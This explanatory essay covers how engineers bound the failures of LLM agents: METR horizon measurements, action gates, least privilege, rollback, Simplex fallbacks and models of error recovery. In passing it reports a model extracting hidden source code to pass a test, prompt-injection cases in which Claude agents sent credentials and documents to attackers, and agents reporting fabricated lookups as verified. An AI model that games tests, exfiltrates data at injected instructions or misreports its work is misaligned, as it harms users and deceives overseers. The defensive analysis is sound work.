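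A rule that makes one agent more reliable can make a more capable agent less reliable. Suppose the maintenance agent has to follow a fixed checklist. The checklist prevents half of the agent's own mistakes, but it doesn't fit every fault, so it introduces a mistake in 0.2% of steps. For an agent that errs on 1% of steps, the total falls to 0.7%, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 99. For an agent that errs on 0.1% of steps, the total rises to 0.25%, and the horizon falls from 693 steps to 277. The second agent makes so few mistakes of its own that the checklist introduces more than it prevents.

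This argument is effective against rules that compensate for a model's weakness, such as step caps, fixed plans and compulsory templates. It has much less force against rules that limit damage. Withholding the key to the live customer database does not hinder an agent on jobs that never need the database. The benefit of withholding it depends on the size of the possible loss as well as on how often the agent errs. Sutton was writing about how to build capable systems and did not address what they should be allowed to access.

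Not all failures come from a lack of capability, either. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code to get a test's expected answer, which took skill, and a weaker model might have failed the task honestly.

### How METR measures horizons

The best-known evidence for the capability view comes from METR, which measures horizons in human working time instead of steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

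$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $H_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. By November the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to Faisal. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November was a work week, which is around that upper figure.

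METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model passes nearly every task, the results give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new suite that followed in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

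The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting, recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

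However, the same proportional increase in the time horizon can represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, came from crossing that easy range, but none of the growth since then did.

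### What the longer horizons come from

Kwa and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to agents being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If they are right, newer agents are more stable as well as more accurate, and the horizon formula's assumption that errors go uncorrected fits them less well than it fit older agents.

The horizon cannot confirm this because it is based only on whether runs succeed. A longer horizon could mean that an agent makes fewer errors, repairs more of them, or needs fewer steps. METR offers some support for the last explanation, noting that agents often write code in one go where a person would work by trial and error. But its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, and an agent could hardly finish that without responding to failed attempts. Recovery probably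 accounts for part of the gain, but the horizon does not measure how much.

### Rare, costly failures

A company can learn little from a 50% horizon about the failures it fears most, because a run that stops harmlessly and a run that deletes the March archive both count as failures. A 50% success rate is also a very low standard for a nightly backup.

METR replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so higher thresholds should too. It does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the horizons do rise together, waiting would be enough to get high reliability. If the 99% horizon is 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon, it would reach today's 50% level after about six doublings, or roughly two years at 131 days per doubling.

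Individual models fit this reply less well than the long trend does. The table uses METR's original tasks. The 50% figures come from the list in *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the 80% figures for the first three models come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.3 |
| o3 | 94 | 20 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 25 | 5.5 |
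| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 27 | 10.7 |

If the error rate per step were constant and the number of steps were proportional to human time, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every model. The actual ratio is larger, and from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by about a third. A company that needed 80% success would therefore have seen little of the year's progress, although the 289 minutes in the last row is an uncertain estimate, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

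The curve also gives a rough estimate of the 99% horizon, $H_{50}/99^{1/\beta}$. The ratio for GPT-5 implies a $\beta$ of about 0.81 and a 99% horizon of half a minute. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate is about seven seconds, shorter than for GPT-5 despite the longer 50% horizon. Neither estimate is reliable, because the calculation follows the curve from about 25 minutes down to less than one, through the range between 30 and 2 minutes where Fithian found that the straight-line assumption fails. *How to game the METR plot* also questions how much the results depend on choosing a logistic curve, though it calls horizon length a more meaningful measure than accuracy. The calculation does show that a longer 50% horizon need not bring a longer 99% horizon. Princeton researchers who measured reliability directly found only small improvements alongside large gains in capability.

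### Horizons at work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam converted scores on a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons and got 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

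Part of the gap may come from the conversion that produced the 26.7-hour figure, which METR did not measure. Another part may come from requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15% of a company's requests are impossible as written, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so even a good agent's 80% horizon will look very short. Still, the combined effect would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold gap.

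Other tests of real work had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

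One explanation is that developers can train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests that are harder for a computer to mark. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

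The maintenance agent would therefore improve more at some parts of a single job than at others. A program can check whether a test file restores from the new backup, so developers can train a model on thousands of backup repairs. Deciding whether anybody still needs the old archive that is filling the disk takes judgment, and an agent that decides wrongly may still pass the restore test.

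## The view that software outside the model must limit its actions

Engineers who hold the third view assume that the model will sometimes make wrong decisions, such as misjudging the old archive, so they build the software around it to limit the damage. In its December 2024 guide, Anthropic suggested programmatic checks between the steps of a workflow and a maximum number of iterations for agents. Its later guidance relies much more on limits that the model cannot change.

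Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, written after April 2026, distinguishes the chance of a failure from the damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows with the agent's access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now grants such access routinely. If a new model makes a tenth as many serious mistakes, but each can do a hundred times as much damage, the expected loss rises tenfold.

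Better judgment would not prevent every loss either. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same, since the request came from the user. A network rule that blocked the upload would have worked however convincing the prompt was, which shows why a company might want a limit that doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything wrong. The exercise tested only one prompt, so its result is not a general failure rate.

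*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account", meaning an account that a program uses. The engineer Addy Osmani goes further in *Agent Harness Engineering*, reporting from experience that a decent model with a great harness does better than a great model with a bad one. The case for limiting damage doesn't depend on that claim, because even an excellent model can have more authority than its task requires.

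### One action through the gate

An action gate is code outside the model that allows, blocks or changes each action the model proposes, or escalates it to a person. Suppose the maintenance agent has found that the backup disk is full, and proposes to delete a 300-gigabyte folder of old test exports. The gate might work like this:

```
function gate(proposal, task):
    request = parse(proposal)
    if request is malformed:                   return reject
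    if request is outside task.authority:      return reject

    state = read_current_state(request.target)
    if preconditions(request) fail in state:   return reject

    if request is irreversible:
        request = reversible_version(request)
        if there is none:                      return escalate

    preview = dry_run(request)
    if preview exceeds task.limits:            return escalate

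    result = run_in_isolation(request)
    if result passes task.checks:              commit; return success
    roll_back(request);                        return failure
```

The gate first parses the proposal into a typed request with a fixed set of fields, in this case an action ("delete folder"), one full path and the expected size. A free-form shell command could delete far more than intended because of one stray character, but it would not fit these fields. Typed requests can also prevent ordinary mistakes. When Anthropic built a coding agent in 2024, the model kept giving wrong file paths after it had changed folders. The engineers made the tool accept only full paths, and the errors stopped.

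The gate then checks whether the task has authority to change the target. The exports folder is on the list of places this task may change, and the March archive is not. The gate would reject a request to delete the archive even if a shortened conversation history no longer included the engineer's remark about it. This works only if someone has turned that remark into a rule, because the gate does not read the conversation.

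The gate then reads the disk itself, because the agent's listing may be out of date. It checks that this is the test disk, that the folder still has roughly the expected size, and that no program is using it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, recommends verifying the target, prerequisites, approval, impact and readiness to roll back before any dangerous action. It also recommends building the confirmation and prerequisite checks into the dangerous tools so that an agent cannot skip them.

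Deletion is irreversible, so the gate changes the request to one that copies the folder to cheap storage on another machine, deletes the original and keeps the copy for 14 days. A recycle bin on the same disk would also be reversible, but it would free no space. The gate passes actions that have no reversible version, such as emailing customers, to a person. AWS's *Predictable task execution*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, similarly routes actions into "autonomous, notify, and approve tiers" according to risk and reversibility.

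A dry run lists what the request would affect without changing anything. It might show that one entry in the folder is a link to the March archive. Anthropic warns about such links because a program that checks a path before following its links can approve a change outside the permitted folder.

The gate now runs the request in a separate process that can reach only the exports folder and the holding storage. Each request carries an idempotency key, a label that prevents a repeat of the same request from having any further effect. Without one, a harness that lost the reply to "add 100 gigabytes to the disk" might retry and add 200 in total. Finally, the gate checks that the copies match the originals, that the disk has the expected free space and that the older backups are intact. If all three checks pass, it commits the change. Otherwise, it copies the folder back.

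Nowaczyk describes an "execution gateway" with most of these checks, and gives its aim as "the boundedness of failure modes" rather than the absence of failure. The agent may still choose the wrong folder, but the company has 14 days to discover the mistake.

### When the gate lacks the information

None of these checks establishes whether anybody needs the exports. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on what any gate can do in this position. Take two situations that call for different decisions, such as "somebody needs the files" and "nobody does". Let $\delta$ measure how well the gate's evidence distinguishes them, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the gate allows an unsafe action, and $1-\beta$ the chance that it allows a useful one when that is safe. Then

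$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

If the evidence looks the same in both situations, a gate that allows 90% of harmless deletions must also allow at least 90% of harmful ones. Better evidence, such as a log of who last opened the files, might raise $\delta$ to 0.6, which would lower that minimum to 30%. With the same evidence, a stricter rule can block more harmful deletions only by also blocking more harmless ones.

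Retries can also get an unsafe action past a gate, even if the agent isn't trying to get round it. Suppose the gate uses a statistical test that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions, and the agent responds to each rejection with a new proposal. Wan and colleagues calculate that, if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe proposal has passed is 40% after ten and 92% after fifty. If the errors always coincide, retrying makes no difference, so the true figure depends on how correlated the test's errors are.

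Their remedy is to approve a set of actions in advance instead of judging each proposal separately. If the gate has already worked out which folders are safe to delete, and that list is right, fifty attempts get the agent no further than one. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the largest chance that the approved set at step $t$ contains any unsafe action, and $\eta$ the chance that the design's other safety assumptions fail. Over $T$ steps,

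$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\alpha_t + \eta.$$

With 200 tool calls and an $\bar\alpha_t$ of 0.01% for each, the sum is 2%. The bound stays the same if the company replaces the model, even with one that is trying to cause harm. This makes it the most exact form of the claim that safety can come from outside the model. But the bound requires that no action can bypass the gate and that a certified fallback is available when the gate rejects a proposal. It also requires a definition of "unsafe" precise enough to compute the set.

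A gate also cannot do all of its checking at once. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give the example of a care-home robot that must visit three rooms. Before the robot sets out, software can check that the plan respects rest periods. But it needs current information to check whether a room has closed for a clinical procedure, and measurements taken while the robot moves to check that it is moving safely. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single guardrail can certify all three conditions. They allow that one component might contain all three stages, so their argument is about the timing of the checks, not the number of programs. If each stage works with probability 99%, all three work at least 97% of the time, whether or not their failures are related.

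Tool descriptions may also leave out some of what a tool does. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness with permission rules, notes that such software can reject unknown tools but cannot infer every consequence of the tools it allows. For example, a tool called "archive project" might cancel everyone's access to the project as well, and the harness would have no rule about that.

### Fixed paths and narrow keys

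A company can avoid some of these questions by giving the agent fewer choices. In a fixed workflow, the model cannot depart from the set steps, and code can check each result before the next step. The model can still give a wrong answer in the correct format. If it labels a broken disk as a full one, the workflow will run the clean-up script for a full disk. A fixed workflow also cannot handle a fault that fits none of its categories.

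Least privilege means giving an agent only the authority its task needs. The maintenance agent might get a credential that expires after an hour and works only on test systems, where it can read logs and change one backup job. If the agent misreads a server name and sends a command to the live database, the database rejects it. The expiry also limits how long anyone can use the credential if it is stolen. AWS says common mistakes include writing permissions with wildcards or for the convenience of a first deployment. Such permissions seem harmless because the agent normally uses only a small part of what they allow.

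An agent with a narrow credential can still make mistakes within its task. If it is allowed to delete exports, it can delete the wrong ones. It can also be hard to tell how much a permission allows. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could send data only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permission for everything the agent can do there.

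As models improve, some restrictions become obsolete, but these limits may become too weak. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness that reset the context of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model tended to finish early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets became "dead weight". The same article warns that a narrow credential also rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do with it, and that assumption may fail as models improve. Anthropic therefore keeps credentials out of the environment where the agent's code runs. A separate program fetches them from a vault and makes the call, so the agent can use a service without holding its key.

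### Budgets, stop rules and limits on replanning

An agent with narrow authority can still waste a night and a large sum of money. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, give each run budgets for tool calls, text, time and risk. If call $i$ costs $c_i$, uses $\ell_i$ tokens (the units of text a model processes) and takes time $\Delta t_i$, then

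$$\sum_i c_i \le B^{\text{tool}}, \qquad \sum_i \ell_i \le B^{\text{tok}}, \qquad \sum_i \Delta t_i \le B^{\text{time}}.$$

The risk budget, by contrast, caps the estimated probability that any single change will break a rule, so it does not limit the total risk over a run. With a cap of 0.1% and fifty changes, the chance of at least one violation could be as high as 5%.

A budget would have ended the run in which an agent waited for a colleague for 81 turns, but it would also end a slow repair that was going well. It also wouldn't prevent a single disastrous call, because that call may be cheap and fast. Stopping can do damage too, if the money runs out when half the archive has moved. A harness should therefore keep a reserve for cleaning up, or check the budget only at points where stopping is safe.

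Even a simple budget can fail to stop a loop. Bilal and colleagues give pseudocode in which the agent repeatedly makes a plan and runs the tool calls in it, and counters advance with each call. If the model keeps returning an empty plan, the counters never advance and the loop never ends. They point this out, and say the loop is guaranteed to end only if the counters never go down, the limits are finite and the stop rules fire. Counting rounds of planning as well as tool calls would fix this.

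Stop rules for repeated calls deal with livelock more directly. The harness might stop an agent that makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result three times in a row. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) notes that real-time systems routinely use watchdogs, which are programs that monitor other programs, for this purpose. The rule misses an agent that rephrases its question each time, and it wrongly stops one that is checking on a long copy. A measure of progress is better where one exists. During a copy, for example, the harness can count the bytes copied and stop the agent only if the count has not changed for ten minutes.

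Agents that change plans too often need another kind of limit, such as Eslami and Yu's minimum dwell time. The belief-desire-intention model, from an older tradition in AI, has a similar rule without the mathematics. An agent commits to a plan and reconsiders it only under stated conditions, which Nowaczyk says makes the agent more predictable and reduces thrashing. He suggests a pipeline for LLM agents that continues with an adopted plan unless new evidence, a failed precondition or excessive risk triggers a review.

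For the maintenance agent, the harness could allow a new plan only after such a trigger, require the agent to remove half-copied files first, and call a person after the third plan. But an agent with a wrong diagnosis will keep to it for longer. The triggers also have to be events that code can detect, such as "the copy failed twice." Deciding whether "the evidence now favors a broken disk" again depends on the model.

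### Staged rollout and rollback

Some errors pass every check because nobody thought to check for them. A staged rollout limits how far they spread. The company applies a new backup setting to one of its forty test servers, called the canary, and watches it for a night before extending the setting to five servers and then to the rest.

The intermediate stages of a rollout can be dangerous even when the final state is sound. While a change spreads through a network, some devices follow the new rules and others the old, and traffic may circle between them. Bilal and colleagues therefore require the important properties to hold at every moment of a rollout. Staging also misses faults that take longer to appear than the observation period. For example, if the new setting makes backups that can't be restored, the canary will look healthy unless someone tries to restore one during that first night.

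Rollback restores a system to its state before an action. Databases can do this exactly for changes inside a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), which proposes a protocol for agents, warns that without transactions or some other means of recovery "a single mistake may cascade into irrecoverable errors". Many actions allow only compensation, a later action that offsets the first. A second payment can reverse a mistaken one, but nobody can unsend an email. Restoring the old state also destroys any work that other people have since built on the change.

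Anthropic stores the record of each run outside the harness so that a new harness can resume the run after a crash, and it replaces failed working environments with fresh ones. This protects the run from technical faults, but it does not undo changes the agent made elsewhere, such as deleting files.

### Simplex, and why it is hard to copy

Control engineers have a stronger pattern for using a component they cannot verify. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller runs the system as long as a simple, verified controller could still take over safely. Sha explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any, and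 then run a quick check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the sorting.

A flight command has no equivalent check, because nobody can say in advance whether it is the right one. Engineers can still determine whether the simple controller could recover the aircraft from the state it would be in after the command. Simplex rejects commands that might make recovery impossible and accepts the others without proof that they are right. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal controller is complex and new, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

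Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part acts in time and works correctly. *GURU* (2026), a multi-agent design for mission-critical engineering and operations, can use the pattern because its fallbacks are existing validated programs, such as an algorithm that detects and avoids other aircraft. A rules engine chooses between these programs and the learned agents.

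The maintenance agent has no simple, verified program to fall back on, one that could repair any backup correctly but more slowly. If one existed, the company would have little need of the agent. The obvious substitute is to stop and call a person. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* describes agents that halt after a failure and return control to the user, and *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) uses a prompt to let agents quit when a situation is risky or ambiguous. Quitting this way depends on the model recognizing the risk, whereas Simplex puts the decision to switch outside the complex component.

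Stopping isn't always safe, either. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, applied Simplex to a laboratory testbed in which computer-controlled cars had been colliding. The new system stopped any car whose location was uncertain. This worked because a stationary car in a laboratory is safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Whether a software agent can stop safely depends on what it has already done. The maintenance agent can stop while reading logs without losing anything, but if it stops after shutting down a live database and before starting the replacement, customers have no service until somebody finishes the job.

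Software also gives less warning. An aircraft usually approaches its limits through a series of measurable states, so a monitor has time to switch controllers, but a single command can delete a healthy database. According to *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for checking changes to cloud systems, safety shields usually stop continuous or reactive controllers from breaking formal rules, whereas an agent's change to a cloud system is a discrete event that requires a probabilistic judgment about its meaning. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from LLMs, keeps the separation between a model that proposes and an independent evaluator that checks, but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, how to adapt such methods to LLM agents remains an open question.

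Designers can still borrow the central rule of allowing only actions that leave a safe fallback available. They can often create the fallback by controlling the order of steps. If the agent must start and test the replacement database before shutting down the old one, it can safely stop at any point. Copying the exports before deleting them has the same effect. The guarantee is weaker than Sha's because nobody has verified the whole system. Some tasks also include a step, such as sending a payment, that can't be made safe to abandon by reordering.

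### Tying autonomy to safeguards

Few companies would build all of these safeguards for an agent that only summarizes logs. Bilal and colleagues define four levels of autonomy, which they call rungs, and require stronger gates and better means of recovery at each higher rung.

| Rung | What the agent may do | Checks | Rollout and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarize and suggest queries | Sources for its statements, removal of sensitive data, rate limits | No changes to roll out, but a record of its evidence |
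| Analyst | Run queries and diagnose faults | References to tool results, stop rules, escalation | A record that includes rejected explanations, and a handover to a person if doubt remains |
| Planner-executor | Propose changes and carry out a few approved kinds | Policy and invariant checks, least privilege, approval | Staged rollout, a rollback plan and a period of observation |
| Closed loop | Act continuously within a narrow set of actions | Strict limits on actions, constant monitoring, regular audits | Automatic rollback and a signed log of actions |

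As an analyst, the maintenance agent would report that the disk is full and cite the log. As a planner-executor, it could move the backup to another disk once the checks had passed. At the highest level of autonomy, it would act every night without asking, but perhaps only to clear three named folders. The most autonomous agent can therefore take only a narrow range of actions, and no agent can make wide-ranging changes without review.

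A gate can also score each change by its possible impact (Blast), its unfamiliarity (Novelty) and the share of the affected settings that tests cover (Coverage):

$$\text{Risk} = a\,\text{Blast} + b\,\text{Novelty} + c\,(1 - \text{Coverage}).$$

The change may proceed if it passes the policy and invariant checks and its score is below the threshold for the agent's rung. Because the score adds its terms together, it can let a high-impact change pass and block a low-impact one. Suppose each term ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of one third, and the threshold is 0.4. A familiar, fully tested change that could take down every server scores 0.33 and passes. A new, untested change to one server, with an impact of 0.05, scores 0.68 and fails. A separate cap on impact would block the first change, and Bilal and colleagues propose one for cloud services.

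They also require the agent to ask when an instruction is unclear. If two changes pass every check but would have different effects, the agent must ask which one the operator wants. For example, an engineer who says "free some space" might accept either deleting the exports or keeping fewer logs, and the checks do not determine which one to choose.

The right level of autonomy can change during a run. Bensalem and colleagues describe an "autonomy envelope" that sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted actions and the maximum number of steps before the next checkpoint. The envelope shrinks when conditions get worse. If the monitoring system goes down, for example, the maintenance agent might lose permission to change anything until the system is back up.

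The ladder is a proposal, and its upper half has had little testing. Of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues examined, eight could only read and diagnose. The other five could propose or carry out limited changes, but no study of them tested the whole sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. The individual parts have a longer record, since network engineers were checking and staging changes well before LLMs, but it is still an assumption that the parts work together around an agent.

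### One more component that can fail

Every safeguard adds code, and that code can fail. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. At Anthropic, the filter that let a user's documents out was a custom component built as a safeguard. Claude Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the user's files. Any fault during the machine's startup made the product unusable. The isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent's actions.

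Safeguards can indeed reduce how often an agent finishes its work. Suppose the maintenance agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of runs and succeeds in the rest. A gate stops nine in ten of those mistakes, but it also wrongly blocks 3% of the good runs. Harmful outcomes fall from 2% to 0.2%, while successful runs fall from 98% to about 95%. The company gains if a blocked run does much less damage than a harmful one, which would be true for a test backup but might not be for an emergency shutdown.

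Sha's work helps explain which safeguards are worth adding. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarizes Sha's finding that dividing effort among different versions of a component can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. A simple, reliable core that protects the critical functions matters most. In the sorting example, adding the unverified program cannot make the output wrong, because correctness depends only on the small verified parts. An extra safeguard helps in the same way if the system stays safe when everything more complex than the safeguard has failed. A second language model that reviews the first may catch many errors, but it is not simple, and both models may misread the same misleading log.

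Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. Across its products, the widely used isolation software held up, and the flaws were in the custom components around it. Its engineers also made the desktop agent more reliable by moving the loop that calls the model out of the virtual machine and leaving only code execution inside. The agent could then respond and help find the fault when the virtual machine failed to start. The engineers say this change weakened security only minimally.

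A safeguard may also change how people use the agent. Anthropic says an advantage of tight isolation is that a company can run an agent without approving each action. This may be sensible, but it replaces human approval with isolation, so a flaw in the isolation will matter more than it did when someone was still checking.

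## Do errors build up faster than agents correct them?

Gates and rollback limit the damage an error can do. How often a company needs them depends on how many errors its agent makes and how many it repairs by itself. The horizon formula assumes that the agent repairs none and that every step carries the same risk of error, regardless of what happened before. Under those assumptions, an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $N$ steps with probability $p^N$.

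Wang and colleagues give a more general form:

$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1-\lambda_t)$$

Here $S_N$ is the chance that a run has not failed after $N$ steps, and $\lambda_t$ is the hazard rate, the chance that it fails at step $t$ given that it has not failed yet. If the hazard is constant, reliability drops by the same proportion at each step, as in $p^N$. If the hazard rises, reliability drops faster. If the hazard falls, an agent that has run for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started.

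If an agent can repair its errors, a run must count as a failure only when the agent can no longer undo the damage. An agent may then make a mistake early in nearly every run and still rarely fail.

### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

Sinha and colleagues used their running-sum task to test whether earlier errors affect later ones. They marked a turn correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake did not count twice. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on. Either the longer context or the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it could have caused the drop.

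To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

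The researchers chose the errors, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the result. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, got worse when the history contained errors, though they were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history.

Reasoning models were largely unaffected by their earlier errors. Qwen3 models that think in writing before they answer were about as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their training may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. A maintenance agent cannot do that so easily, because it has to know which disk it has already changed, so the result may not carry over to agents' work.

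Other remedies were less effective. Removing all but the most recent turns helped, but this suits a task in which the model needs only the latest total. Asking models to recheck their totals helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. This is weaker evidence than the edited histories, since an agent may repeat a mistake only because the task is too hard for it.

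Self-conditioning begins only after an agent makes an error, so it matters for agents that could still have recovered. It does not lower $p^N$, because if one error ruins the task, the run has already failed by then.

### Adding recovery to the model

Wang and colleagues describe a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step of a clean run, the agent makes an error with probability $q$, and the run becomes contaminated. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability $r$, fails irreversibly with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated.

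The average length of a run follows from two equations. Let $M_c$ be the expected number of steps before failure from a clean state, and $M_x$ the number from a contaminated one. A clean run lasts $1/q$ steps on average before an error, so $M_c = 1/q + M_x$. From a contaminated state, the agent takes one step and then continues from wherever it lands, so $M_x = 1 + rM_c + (1-r-b)M_x$. Solving these gives

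$$M_c = \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{b}\left(1 + \frac{r}{q}\right).$$

Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with an error rate of 0.03 and a failure rate of 0.05. The table starts from those values and shows what each change would do.

| Case | Error rate $q$ | Failure rate $b$ | Recovery rate $r$ | Average steps before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 | 53 |
| No recovery, half the errors | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0 | 87 |
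| Recovery | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 253 |
| Recovery, half the errors | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 487 |
| Recovery, half the failure rate | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.3 | 473 |

Halving the errors adds about 33 steps when the agent cannot recover and about 233 when it can. A better LLM should lower $q$ and raise $r$, while a gate that blocks irreversible actions mainly lowers $b$. In this mathematical model, each improvement increases the benefit of the others, so a company would gain most by combining them.

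The model also shows that the delay between an error and its consequences is enough to make the hazard rise, even when the agent's error rate stays constant. A clean run cannot fail on its first step, because it must become contaminated first. With no recovery, the hazard starts at zero, reaches about 1.7% after 20 steps and approaches 3%.

These numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that $r$ and $b$ are constant. Self-conditioning could lower $r$ as errors accumulate in the context. An agent might then have a good chance of repairing a mistake on the next step and almost none fifty steps later.

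### Where unrepaired errors begin

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find out where errors enter. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and traced the failure to its earliest cause. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and its visible result was 67% of the run. In 40 of the 95 runs, the cause was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 25, an agent had made something up, such as the result of a lookup it never performed.

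The record often contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of 68 such runs. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

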